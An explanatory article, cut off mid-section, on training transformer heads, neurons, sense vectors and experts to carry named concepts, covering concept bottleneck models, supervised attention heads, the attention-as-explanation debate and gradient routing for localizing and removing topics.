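# Training transformer heads, neurons, sense vectors and experts to carry named concepts

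## What does it mean to give part of a transformer a named concept?

A transformer is a kind of neural network that researchers introduced for machine translation in 2017. It now underlies most large language models and many image classifiers. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set by a training procedure rather than by hand, so its makers do not know in advance which part will do what. Interpretability research tries to find out, mostly by searching a trained network for concepts. A concept is a property or topic that a person can name and recognise in an input, such as "sport", "direct object" or "red wing".

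In a smaller body of work, researchers instead pick a part of the network before or during training, choose the concept it should carry, and use labelled data to link the two. An assigned component is a part that got its concept this way.

Training corrects a network's weights in many small steps. The network makes a prediction, and a loss function measures the error as a number. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which to change each weight slightly to lower that number. The weights are moved a little in that direction, and the process repeats with the next example. Every method of assigning a named concept to part of the network changes something in this loop or in the network's layout.

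### The parts

A text transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) made it standard to describe every later layer as adding something to that vector. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. Attention layers and feed-forward layers alternate, each taking its input from the stream and adding its output back. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens are the model's candidates for the next token.

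Because the components' outputs are added together, a researcher can scale one of them or set it to zero and still run the rest of the network. Ablation means setting a component's output or weights to zero to see what the model loses.

An attention layer consists of several attention heads in parallel, and heads are the only parts that move information from one token position to another. A head computes weights over the tokens, which determine where it takes information from, and a value vector for each token, which is the information it moves. It then adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream. In the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet", a head that places most of its weight on "keys" could bring over the fact that the subject is plural, which makes "are" a better continuation than "is". Elhage and colleagues point out that the choice of source token is separable from what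 the head moves. A concept can therefore go into either half of a head.

Feed-forward layers work on one position at a time. They consist of neurons, typically four times as many as there are numbers in the stream. Neuron i compares the stream x with its own input vector kᵢ, passes the result through a nonlinear function φ (for instance ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero), and multiplies its output vector vᵢ by what comes out. Leaving aside constant terms, the layer's output is a sum over neurons:

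φ(x·k₁)v₁ + φ(x·k₂)v₂ + φ(x·k₃)v₃ + …

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposes that kᵢ detects a pattern in the text and vᵢ promotes the tokens that tend to follow it. A feed-forward slice is a chosen subset of these neurons with their input and output vectors. Because the layer is a sum, one can remove a slice without changing the other neurons. Mixture-of-experts models replace one feed-forward layer with several, called experts, and add a small router that sends each token to a few of them.

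### Why trained neurons mix concepts

Some neurons are monosemantic, meaning that they respond to only one concept. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observed in *Toy Models of Superposition*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives an example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several concepts. It may fire for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context.

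The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network can store more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles to one another. This works because most concepts are absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in a tiny network that compresses a list of concepts x into fewer numbers, h = Wx, and is trained to recover the list as x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

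For example, a network with b = 0 might store three concepts ("sport", "law" and "cooking") in two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart: sport at (1, 0), law at (−0.5, 0.87) and cooking at (−0.5, −0.87). To read a concept back, the network multiplies each of the two stored numbers by the matching number in that concept's direction and adds the products.

| Text is about | Stored pair | Readings for sport, law, cooking | After ReLU |
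|---|---|---|---|
| sport | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| law | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| sport and law | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one concept is present, it is recovered perfectly, because ReLU removes the negative interference. When two are present, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out and none is recovered.

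Whether sharing dimensions works better than dropping a concept depends on how often concepts appear together. If each concept appears independently in one text out of a hundred, sharing gives an average squared error of about 0.00015 per text. A network that gave sport and law their own dimensions and dropped cooking would have an error of 0.01, about sixty times as large. If each concept appears in half of all texts, sharing is worse, with an error of 0.56 compared with 0.50 for dropping one. The networks trained by Elhage and colleagues made the same switch as features became rarer. Given five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, they kept only the two most important features, at right angles, when features were common, and arranged all five as a pentagon when each was absent 90% of the time.

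Someone inspecting single neurons would look at the stored numbers one at a time. The first number changes with all three topics, and the second goes up for law and down for cooking. Neither number can be named after a single topic, even though the two together represent all three.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to real models, as the toy-model paper acknowledges. Superposition is also probably not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, cites a mathematical result that random starting weights can produce them even when there are more neurons than features. In that case, making the network wider would not be enough to separate the concepts.

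Recent evidence also suggests that neurons are more useful units of analysis than their reputation implies. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 200 neurons are enough to make verbs agree with their subjects in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. When all other feed-forward neurons were frozen at their average values, the model kept almost all of its preference for the correct verb form. This set of neurons is as compact as what the researchers got from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that re-express a model's activity as a larger set of rarely active features. However, the result doesn't show that any one of these neurons handles only agreement, which would be a stronger finding.

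### Roles found after training

Attention heads are the best-known example of transformer parts that take on roles nobody assigned them. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) trained ordinary models to translate from English and checked which token each head gave the most weight. Some heads chose the neighbouring word at least 90% of the time, while others followed grammatical relations. In the English–Russian model, the best head for linking a verb to its direct object was right 78% of the time, compared with 41% for always guessing the most common relative position. The best head for linking a noun to its adjective scored 74%, compared with 72% for guessing by position, which is little evidence that it tracked grammar. One head in the first layer tended to choose the rarest words in the sentence. When the researchers removed 38 of the 48 heads in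 the encoder, the half of the model that processes the source sentence, translation quality fell by only 0.15 points of BLEU (a standard score out of 100). Heads with recognisable roles were the last to be removed.

However, heads and roles did not match one to one, since several heads followed the same relation and some heads that survived pruning followed more than one.

A newer method, described in *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025), starts from the concept. It takes a list of words that represent the concept, such as country names, and looks up their vectors in the unembedding matrix. It then ranks all the heads by how much of the variation in each head's output a combination of those vectors can explain. To test the ranking, Basile and colleagues reversed the sign of the top eight country heads in the language model Mistral-7B, 0.8% of its heads. The model's performance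 dropped noticeably on trivia questions with a country as the answer and declined more gradually on other questions. Reversing randomly chosen heads made no significant difference. Basile and colleagues attribute the decline on other questions to overlap in subject matter. They may be right, but the experiment can't rule out that the same heads also have unrelated functions.

Researchers who look for roles in a trained model can find only those that training happened to produce. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B and looked for small groups of neurons that recur together. They found thousands, including six neurons in six layers that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". But such a group accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on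 only 10.3% of new prompts. The limits of the search may explain some of the other prompts, but a person who needs a component for a particular concept still has no assurance that one exists.

Assignment means choosing a concept first and then training a component to match it. This is narrower than "intrinsic interpretability", which *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) defines as requiring the interpretable parts to lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. A model can meet that definition even if nobody named its parts beforehand. For example, one model in the survey forces its internal states into combinations of entries from a learned codebook, and a person has to work out afterwards what the entries mean.

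### The concept bottleneck model

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) provides the template for much of the work on assignment. Its model first predicts concepts from the input, then predicts a label from the concepts. One application predicts the severity of arthritis from a knee x-ray, using ten clinical findings as concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other predicts which of 200 species a photographed bird belongs to, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. To build such a model from an existing network, one resizes a layer to have one neuron per concept, trains each neuron to match its concept, and predicts the label from those neurons alone.

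The version of most interest here trains both steps at once, on the loss

task loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses),

where the task loss measures errors in the label, each concept loss measures errors in one named neuron, and λ sets how much the names matter. As λ approaches zero, the model turns back into an ordinary network whose middle layer means whatever training makes it mean.

The constraint had little effect on accuracy. On x-rays, the jointly trained model had a slightly smaller error than a standard network (0.418 against 0.441 on the severity scale). On birds it did somewhat worse, misclassifying 19.9% of photographs where the standard network misclassified 17.5%. For the bird attributes, training neurons to represent them worked better than looking for them after training. When Koh and colleagues used a linear classifier to read the attributes from the standard network's neurons,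 it got 9.3% of them wrong, while the bottleneck's own neurons got 3.1% wrong.

The bottleneck also lets a user correct the model. If a radiologist sees that a bone spur the model detected is an artefact of the image, she can overwrite that neuron's value, and the predicted severity changes accordingly. This works only because the model uses that neuron to compute the label. A comparison model that predicted the concepts on a side branch had the lowest error of any version on birds (16.2%), but overwriting its concept predictions did not change the species it predicted.

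One feature of this design that matters for transformers is its labels. The bird experiment gave every member of a species the same attributes, so a crow photographed with its wings out of sight was still labelled as having black wings, and a neuron could match its labels by recognising crows. Matching the labels therefore does not show that a neuron carries only its concept. Researchers call any extra information it carries concept leakage.

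The other is the layer's position. Both applications used convolutional networks, an older design for images, and put the bottleneck close to the output, with only a small classifier after it. The large network that produces the concept values stays as opaque as before. One could add a similar layer near the output of a language model, but that is different from giving a concept to a head or a feed-forward slice in the middle. Many unnamed layers follow such a head, and the residual stream carries information past it, so it is not a bottleneck in the sense of Koh and colleagues.

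### Three ways to assign a role

The most direct way to give a component a named concept is to add a term to the loss that compares the component's activity with a label and penalises the difference. For a neuron, the label may record whether a text is about sport. For an attention head, it may record which word is the grammatical parent of the current one, and the term then penalises attention to any other word. The added term controls what the chosen component does, but it doesn't stop the rest of the network from learning the same concept too.

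*Gradient Routing* (2024) describes the general method of using a mask to control which parts of a network each training example may update. The mask can be implemented with a stop-gradient, which leaves a component's value unchanged in the forward pass but blocks the gradient in the backward pass. Texts about sport could then update one slice of a feed-forward layer, while other texts update the rest. The label is used to sort the data. The loss doesn't require the neurons in the slice to be active on sport and silent otherwise, so how selectively they respond has to be measured after training.

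The remaining way is to build the network with separate parts. Gao and colleagues discuss the Backpack language model, which stores several fixed sense vectors for each word in its vocabulary. The model predicts from a weighted sum of these vectors, and context determines only the weights, which are non-negative. Each sense vector therefore always pushes the output in the same direction, though its strength varies with context. Experts behind a router are also separate parts. This separation doesn't give the parts names, so someone still has to supply labels during training or find the parts' roles by inspecting them later.

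Methods often combine these approaches. The concept bottleneck, for example, has a loss term for each neuron and an architecture that predicts the label only from those neurons.

### What people want from it

People assign concepts to components partly in the hope of explaining the model's outputs. If a neuron means "bone spur", its value gives a reason for the output that a radiologist can check. People also want to steer the model, which means changing a component's activation to push the output towards or away from a concept, and to remove concepts from the model.

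A model can be steered without first assigning concepts to its components. In *From Concepts to Components*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025) located five heads associated with French in Gemma-2-2B, an already trained model, and reversed the sign of their output. The share of French questions that the model answered in French fell from 85.35% to 1.66%. But when they reversed the "San Francisco" heads, a request for five cities in California produced New York City, London and Chicago, so those heads evidently carried more than one city. Assigning a concept to a component is an attempt to set the concept's boundary beforehand.

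Removal is the most demanding of these aims. In the group of neurons that Shilov and colleagues found for "an", deleting any single neuron did almost no damage because the others compensated. Only deleting several at once disrupted the prediction. Deleting a concept from an ordinary network therefore requires finding all such copies. Assigning the concept to one known part of the network during training could make that search unnecessary, but only if the other parts have not learned it too. A loss term on one neuron may produce an excellent detector for sport without making the topic any easier to remove.

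## Can an attention head be trained to follow a named relation?

An attention head's weights are easier to train towards a label than its value vectors. The weights are non-negative and add up to one, like a classifier's predicted probabilities, so a standard classification loss can compare them with a label marking the correct word.

Relations fit this format well, whereas a topic such as "sport" fits it badly because it does not name a position. A label can record that "saw" is the syntactic parent of "sloth", that an English word translates a particular German one, or that a phrase refers to a certain region of an image. Researchers have trained heads on all three kinds of relation.

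### The loss on one row of weights

To compute the weights for one token, a head compares that token's query vector with the key vector of every token it can attend to. Each comparison gives a score. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by the sum of all of them, which produces a probability distribution over positions. The weights for all the tokens form a matrix with one row per token.

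Take the sentence "Maria saw the sloth", and suppose that the chosen head should attend from each word to its syntactic parent, the word it depends on grammatically. "Sloth" is the object of "saw", so the target for its row is a weight of 1 on "saw" and 0 elsewhere. Suppose also that the untrained head favours the neighbouring word "the". The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the weight on the labelled word. Here that weight is 0.20, and the loss is about 1.6. The gradient for each score turns out to be the weight minus the target, and a training step moves the scores the opposite way:

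| Word | Score | Weight | Target | Gradient | New score | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| saw | 1 | 0.20 | 1 | −0.80 | 1.80 | 0.45 |
| the | 2 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 | 1.47 | 0.32 |
| sloth | 0 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.07 |

After one step "saw" has the largest weight, and the loss has fallen to 0.8. A real optimiser cannot edit the scores directly. It changes the matrices that produce the queries and keys, and also the earlier layers that feed them, so progress is slower and every sentence pulls on the same numbers. The full training loss is

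task loss + λ × (average of −log A[t, parent(t)]),

where A[t, q] is the weight from token t to token q. If the label allows several positions, the target row can be any distribution, and the loss measures the mismatch between the two rows.

### What this loss leaves free

The head's output at token t is, up to a fixed matrix, the sum over q of A[t, q] × v_q, where v_q is the value vector of token q. The added loss contains A but not v.

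Suppose training brings the weight on "saw" to 0.99. The position of "sloth" then receives almost exactly the value vector of "saw". That vector might encode the verb's past tense, its subject (Maria), or the topic of the text, because by the middle of the network earlier heads have brought information from other words to the position of "saw". If every value vector were zero, the head would transmit nothing, and the added loss would still be 0.01. Only the task loss trains that layer's value matrix, in whatever way helps the task.

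A head can attend to a token's syntactic parent without carrying information about it. To carry that information, the head's values must also encode it, and later layers must use it. Other heads may still learn the same relation, which researchers have tried to prevent by masking gradients.

### A head for syntactic parents

Strubell, Verga and colleagues (2018), in *Linguistically-Informed Self-Attention for Semantic Role Labeling*, trained one transformer head in this way for semantic role labelling, the task of working out who did what to whom in a sentence. Many errors in earlier systems came from parsing mistakes, such as attaching a prepositional phrase to the wrong word.

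Strubell and colleagues made two changes to the basic method. First, the chosen head scored pairs of words with a formula, taken from an existing grammatical parser, that puts an extra learned matrix between query and key. Second, during training they replaced the head's attention weights with the correct parents from the annotated data, so the later layers learned to work with an accurate parse while the head was still learning to produce one. At test time, the later layers used the head's own weights. One could instead run a separate parser and write its output into the head, without any retraining.

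The head learned its relation well. It gave the most weight to the correct parent for 94.9% of words in newspaper text, and for 90.3% in the Brown corpus, which differs from the training text. The separate parser chose the correct parent for 96.5% of words in the newspaper text and 92.6% in the Brown corpus.

The gains in role labelling were modest. On newspaper text, the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, out of 100) was 83.72 for a version of the network with no syntactic supervision and 83.61 with the supervised head. Substituting the separate parser's output raised it to 84.99 on newspaper text, and from 71.91 to 74.66 on the Brown corpus. With stronger word vectors as input, the supervised head alone raised F1 by about half a point on newspaper text and 1.7 points on Brown.

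The substitution is more useful as an experiment on the head than as a way to gain a point of F1. Strubell and colleagues found that replacing the head's parse with the separate parser's raised F1 from 74.33 to 76.96 on sentences where only the parser was completely correct, and lowered it from 79.69 to 77.73 where only the head was. Each comparison uses the same sentences before and after, so later layers must be using the attention row. The experiment doesn't show what the value vectors carry once the row points at the right word. It may be grammatical information or anything else about the parent that helps to label roles.

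### Word alignments in translation

A word alignment records which source word each translated word corresponds to. Translation software uses alignments, for example, to put a hyperlink or italics on the right words of the output. In 2016, several groups used alignments to supervise the attention of older, recurrent translation networks. Garg, Peitz and colleagues did the same for a single transformer head in *Jointly Learning to Align and Translate with Transformer Models* (2019).

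They first averaged the heads in each decoder layer of an ordinary German–English model (the decoder is the half that produces the translation). The average from the fifth of the six layers came closest to human alignments, with an error rate of 32.6%, compared with 94.5% for the third. They then arbitrarily picked one head in the fifth layer and added a cross-entropy loss to it with λ = 0.05. The labels came either from the model's own fifth-layer average or from GIZA++, a statistical alignment tool.

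The decoder computes its attention before it has chosen the next word, so the head has to align a word that doesn't exist yet. To handle this, Garg and colleagues ran the decoder twice on each training example. They computed the translation loss with later words hidden and the alignment loss with the whole translation visible. This lowered the alignment error rate from 25.4% to 20.2%. Training with GIZA++ labels lowered it to 16.0%, compared with 18.9% for GIZA++ itself. In a larger experiment, the supervised head barely changed translation quality. German to English scored 33.1 BLEU with and without it, and English to German scored 28.8 with it and 28.7 without it.

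The supervised head is a useful alignment tool but a weak example of a head carrying a concept, partly by design. Garg and colleagues supervised only one head so that the model could either use that head's output or rely on the other heads. BLEU scores did not change, which is consistent with either. The best alignments also come from running the model over a finished translation. The head has less information while the model is choosing words, so an accurate alignment doesn't necessarily show how the model produced the translation.

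### Syntactic distance in a language model

Syntax poses the same difficulty in models that write text from left to right. After "The author next to the senators", the grammatical parent of "author" is the verb, which the model has not produced yet.

Yoshida, Someya and Oseki (2024), in *Tree-Planted Transformers*, therefore used a graded target. For each upcoming word, they counted the steps in the syntax tree between that word and every earlier word, and made the target weight shrink exponentially with the count. If the next word is "is", then in a typical parse "author" is one step away and "senators" four, so their target weights are about 0.52 and 0.03. A head that follows this target puts most weight on the subject, which determines whether the verb should be "is" or "are". Training needs a parser to build the targets, but the finished model runs without one.

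Yoshida and colleagues trained their model from scratch on about 1.8 million sentences, using the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 (144 heads and 124 million parameters). They supervised one head in the last layer with λ = 0.5. Accuracy rose from 71.7% to 77.1% on SyntaxGym, which tests whether a model gives grammatical continuations a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, barely changed, from 47.5 to 47.7.

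Two comparisons support the idea that the improvement came from the syntax in the labels. Accuracy was 69.0% with random distances as targets and 70.1% with plain distance in the sentence. More supervision did not help. One supervised head worked better than three, six or twelve, and accuracy also fell when λ went above 0.5. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that several supervised heads would hold redundant information and interfere with non-syntactic information. Each figure is an average of only two training runs.

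The supervised head itself may not produce the better grammar. To distribute its attention weight by syntactic distance, a head in the last layer needs a residual stream that already contains information about the parse, and the added loss trains the eleven layers below to put it there. The other eleven heads in the last layer can read the same information, so the gain in grammar might come mostly through them. Only ablating the supervised head could test this.

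### Localization heads in a vision-language model

*Look at Where You Think* (Wang, Wu and Wang, October 2026), the most recent of these experiments, starts from heads that already do roughly what the researchers want. It uses Qwen3.5-4B, an open model that takes images and text and writes out its reasoning before it answers. A 4K photograph enters the model as about 8,100 visual tokens, and a kite in the photograph may cover only a handful of them. When the reasoning mentions the kite, some head has to pick out those few tokens.

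Wang and colleagues ranked the model's 128 standard attention heads on 96 questions for which they had a box around the relevant object. A head ranked high if it put more attention inside the box than inside boxes of the same size elsewhere. The ranking did not depend on whether the model answered correctly. Setting the top four heads to zero lowered accuracy on three benchmarks of small details in large images from 74.1% to 60.3%, while doing the same to four random heads from the same layers lowered it by only 0.6 points. This experiment therefore starts with evidence that the model already used the heads before any supervision, which is missing for the translation head. It is also a borderline case of assignment, because the labels sharpened a role that the heads had already learned in ordinary training.

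The loss applies to the top ten heads at the places where the reasoning states a fact about a labelled object. If the model is about to write "kite", the loss compares the share of the head's image attention that falls on the kite's patches, p(G), with the share on an equal number of background patches, p(B):

loss = −log( p(G) / (p(G) + p(B)) ).

A head with 3% of its image attention on the kite and 1% on the background has a preference of 0.75 and a loss of 0.29. A head with no preference has a preference score of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. The loss was designed to depend only on the ratio of kite to background attention, so that a head cannot lower it by attending more to the image as a whole. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues increased the top four heads' attention to the entire image, and accuracy didn't improve.

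Training had two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues trained the model further on 65 correct answers it had written itself. They applied the attention loss to just 44 tokens in 15 of those answers. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model generated several answers to each question, and training made the correct ones more likely. They added the attention loss only to the correct answers in this stage.

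The attention loss moves the ten heads' attention into the boxes. During 50 steps of the second stage, their preference for the labelled object rose from 0.760 to 0.860, while in a control run without the loss it ended at 0.761. The effect carried over to V\*, a benchmark neither stage trained on, where the preference was 0.895 with the loss and 0.842 without it.

The effect on accuracy is less clear. The full method reached 76.6%, compared with 74.1% for the original model. Adding the attention loss during fine-tuning raised accuracy by 1.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 2.9) when both versions then went through the same reinforcement learning. Adding it in the second stage raised accuracy by another 0.9 points (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.2), which could be noise. Wang and colleagues trained each reinforcement-learning version only once.

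Better attention doesn't seem to fully explain the gains in accuracy. The heads' attention clearly shifted in the second stage, where the accuracy gain is uncertain. The gain from the first stage is better supported, but the heads' preference after that stage was 0.76, close to the roughly 0.75 that Wang and colleagues measured in the original model on other text. Fine-tuning may have changed the heads in a way that this average doesn't capture, or it may have improved accuracy in some other way. The answers also became about 20% shorter.

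In a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which answers directly, attention and accuracy did rise together. The share of image attention inside the box rose from 0.19 to 0.56 after fine-tuning with the loss, but only to 0.21 without it. After reinforcement learning, the version with the loss was 2.5 points more accurate on two benchmarks. To measure attention, however, the researchers chose the heads separately for each question using the correct box, as they had in training.

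A useful further control would be to apply the same loss to ten randomly chosen heads of Qwen3.5-4B, which Wang and colleagues did not evaluate. They did run EASE, which supervises the average of all heads in a layer, and it scored 73.6%. But EASE also differs in its loss and training, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the choice of heads matters.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

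Researchers already disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's output in heads that nobody had supervised. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that they mostly do not. They studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and keep a running summary, with an attention layer on top. In a footnote, they mention that one of them had earlier presented supervised attention as a source of interpretability.

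They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, words with high weight should also be important by other measures, such as how much the output changes when the word is deleted. The agreement was weak. For film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of importance was about 0.37, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For sorting hockey posts from baseball posts, it was around 0.1.

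Different weights should also lead to a different prediction, but Jain and Wallace found a negative review where the prediction barely changed. The model's attention fell on "waste", which looks like a sensible reason for its prediction. Another set of weights, concentrated on "was", gave practically the same output, so the two sets cannot both be the reason for it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's results on correlation but rejected their argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for a new set of attention weights for each text, independently of the parameters that compute them. No trained model had produced those weights, so they are not weights the model might equally well have used. Wiegreffe and Pinter also held that attention can provide an explanation even if it is not the only one.

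In their supporting experiments, fixing all the weights to be equal hardly changed performance on the two news datasets (0.964 against 0.960 on one of them). Attention does little on such tasks, so they are a poor test of whether it explains anything. They also gave the learned weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. For predicting diabetes from hospital notes, this network had an F1 score of 0.753 (out of 1) with those weights, 0.699 when it learned its own, and 0.404 with equal weights. It scored 0.503 with weights trained to differ as much as possible from the originals while keeping the predictions similar. On an anaemia dataset, though, those alternative weights did as well as the originals, so the reply doesn't hold for every dataset.

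Others have questioned whether attention is worth defending. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommends saliency methods for finding out which input words mattered, since they were designed for that purpose. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) gave people attention maps for tasks where attention does agree with other measures of importance, and concluded that the maps were ineffective at increasing people's trust in the model or reliance on it. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) predicts that the debate will not end soon.

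Jain and Wallace also tested a simpler network in which each word's vector contains nothing about its neighbours, and the correlation for film reviews rose to about 0.65. This is probably because in a recurrent network the vector at "waste" also holds information about the rest of the review, so the position with the highest weight is not the only source of the model's information. This matters for supervised heads because the middle layers of a transformer also mix information between positions, and a loss that fixes a head's attention weights does not prevent that.

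Supervision settles which relation the head should follow, so the head's accuracy can be measured. Experiments are still needed to show whether the output depends on that relation. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection about detached weights has less force here, because the later layers in Strubell and colleagues' model had learned from attention rows with all the weight on one parent. When they wrote a different parse into the attention head in that same form, the output got better or worse along with the parse.

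## Can a topic be confined to chosen heads and neurons by masking gradients?

A loss term on one head doesn't stop other heads from learning the same relation. Gradient routing leaves the loss unchanged and limits which weights each piece of training text can update. The method suits topics because its labels classify whole texts or single words and don't have to identify a position in the sentence.

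### One line of code

In *Gradient Routing*, the core of the method is one line of Python, applied to a layer's output:

`x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()`

Here `act` is the layer's list of activations, `mask` is a list of numbers the researcher chooses for each training text, and `detach()` is the stop-gradient. The two terms add up to `act`, so the mask doesn't change the forward pass. In the backward pass, only the first term passes back a gradient, and the mask scales it.

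Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations 2 and 3, and a text about sport has the mask (1, 0). The next layer still receives 2 and 3, because the mask changes only the gradients. If the gradients are −0.5 and −0.4, they become −0.5 and 0, so training adjusts the weights that feed the first neuron but not those that feed the second. A mask value of 0.5 would halve an update. A negative value for the second neuron would reverse its update, pushing it away from whatever helps with sport.

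This mask protects only the weights leading into a neuron. The gradient for the neuron's output vector depends on its activation, which is still 3, and on the gradient from later in the network. So a text about sport can still change what the second neuron adds to the residual stream.

### Digits in two halves

The first test used an autoencoder rather than a transformer. The autoencoder was a small network that compresses a picture of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and then redraws the picture from them. The researchers routed digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and digits 5 to 9 to the last 16. To check the split, they trained a separate decoder to redraw every digit from the last 16 numbers alone. Its average error per pixel was 0.08 for digits 5 to 9 and 0.32 for digits 0 to 4, for which it drew almost the same picture every time.

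Masking alone did not produce this split. Training also penalised large numbers in the encoding and correlations between its two halves. Without these penalties, in a version that trained a different main decoder for each group of digits, the errors were 0.08 and 0.09. In another test, which helps to explain this result, an ordinary autoencoder trained only on digits 5 to 9 encoded digits 0 to 4 equally well, probably because all digits consist of similar strokes.

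A mask controls which examples a weight learns from, but not which inputs it responds to after training. In a language model, for example, a neuron that learned only from recipes might come to detect lists of quantities, and so respond to chemistry as well.

### The California dimension

In the next experiment, the researchers trained a 20-layer transformer language model with 303 million parameters on educational web pages. Wherever the next token was "California", they blocked the gradient in layers 6 to 18 for every dimension of the residual stream except the first. In those layers, learning to predict the word could change only the weights that write into that dimension.

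They then ranked all tokens by how closely their unembedding vectors pointed along the dimension. Variants of "California" came first, followed by Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida and Arizona, although the researchers had not routed any of these other words. Further down the top 300 were Yosemite, Schwarzenegger and almonds, but also Japan, Chile, Harvard and "villain".

Changing the dimension's value also steered the model's output. California happened to lie on the negative side, so the researchers added −30 to the dimension after layer 10 and let the model write freely. Four of the five samples they printed mention California, compared with none of the five samples without steering. One of the four includes the sentence "The California wine industry is the third largest industry in Florida", and the fifth steered sample is about the nervous system.

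*Gradient Routing* counts the appearance of Oregon and Texas as a success, because a very narrow label localised a broader concept. Some of this might have happened anyway, since words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar unembedding vectors in ordinary models, and moving California to one dimension could therefore move Oregon there too. Either way, someone who wanted a dimension for California gets one for American states and, more loosely, for places. Both tests also measure only what the dimension promotes, not how much the model could still write about California without it.

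### Expand, route and ablate

Removing a topic is a harder test. The researchers tried it on a transformer with 28 million parameters that writes children's stories. The target topic was any story mentioning trees, forests or woodland, which covered a fifth of the training data. Their procedure has three steps:

1. **Expand.** Add 64 new feed-forward neurons to each of the first five layers.
2. **Route.** In the target stories, scale the gradients in the original parts of those layers according to the word. "Tree" occurs only in target stories and gets −0.75, so training pushes the original parts away from predicting it. "Bird" is about four times as common in target stories as elsewhere and gets about 0.27. Words that are equally common in both get close to 1.
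3. **Ablate.** Delete the new neurons, then train for a step or two on 64 other stories to repair the damage.

A control model that went through the same steps without routing lost almost nothing when the researchers deleted its extra neurons, which shows that routing had put something into the routed model's extra neurons. The most important comparison is with data filtering, which discards the labelled stories and trains from scratch on the rest. When the researchers labelled only some of the target stories, their procedure removed more of the topic than filtering did. With complete labels, filtering held up better when they retrained the models on target stories. The procedure also made the model worse at all other stories. One ablated model continued an opening about a big oak tree with "So one day it got a yummy."

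In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, the researchers routed 20 words connected with virology, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web pages, so the model evidently also relied on them heavily for general text. The effect became selective only after the researchers had repaired the model with ordinary text and then retrained it on two virology examples. The remaining increases were 0.18 for virology and 0.03 for ordinary pages. The virology increase was still 0.17 when the 20 routed words were left out of the measurement, so the effect was not limited to those words.

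### Absorption

Routing beats filtering when labels are missing, even though a target text without a label trains the whole network under both methods. *Gradient Routing* proposes an explanation called absorption. Labelled texts first create useful features in the chosen region. Those features then help to predict related unlabelled texts, which reduces the error on them. With less error left to correct, training pushes the rest of the network less strongly to learn the same features.

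To illustrate how this could work, suppose that predicting a certain word correctly takes a total push of 1, which can come from the assigned slice, the rest of the network, or both. At each step, every part that is free to learn increases its push by 0.2 times the remaining gap. Training alternates between labelled texts, which train only the slice, and unlabelled texts, which train both parts.

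| Step | Text | Gap before | Slice after | Rest after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | labelled | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 2 | unlabelled | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 3 | labelled | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| 4 | unlabelled | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| 20 | unlabelled | nearly 0 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

Deleting the slice leaves a push of 0.31. If a filter had discarded the ten labelled texts instead, the network would have learned a push of 0.89 from the ten the filter missed.

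Absorption can work only if the slice takes part in predicting the unlabelled texts. A comparison design with separate experts for each kind of data switched off the target topic's expert for unlabelled stories, and removing the topic failed whenever any labels were missing.

### Selective gradient masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) changed the method to also protect the output vectors and to reduce the damage from ablation. They reserve one attention head and a few dozen feed-forward neurons in every layer. The reserved weights include the head's query, key and value matrices, its share of the matrix that writes to the residual stream, and the neurons' input and output vectors.

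Their version, selective gradient masking, computes the gradients for the whole network in the usual way and only then sets some of them to zero. Masking activations, by contrast, also changes the gradients that reach earlier layers. The training data fall into three groups:

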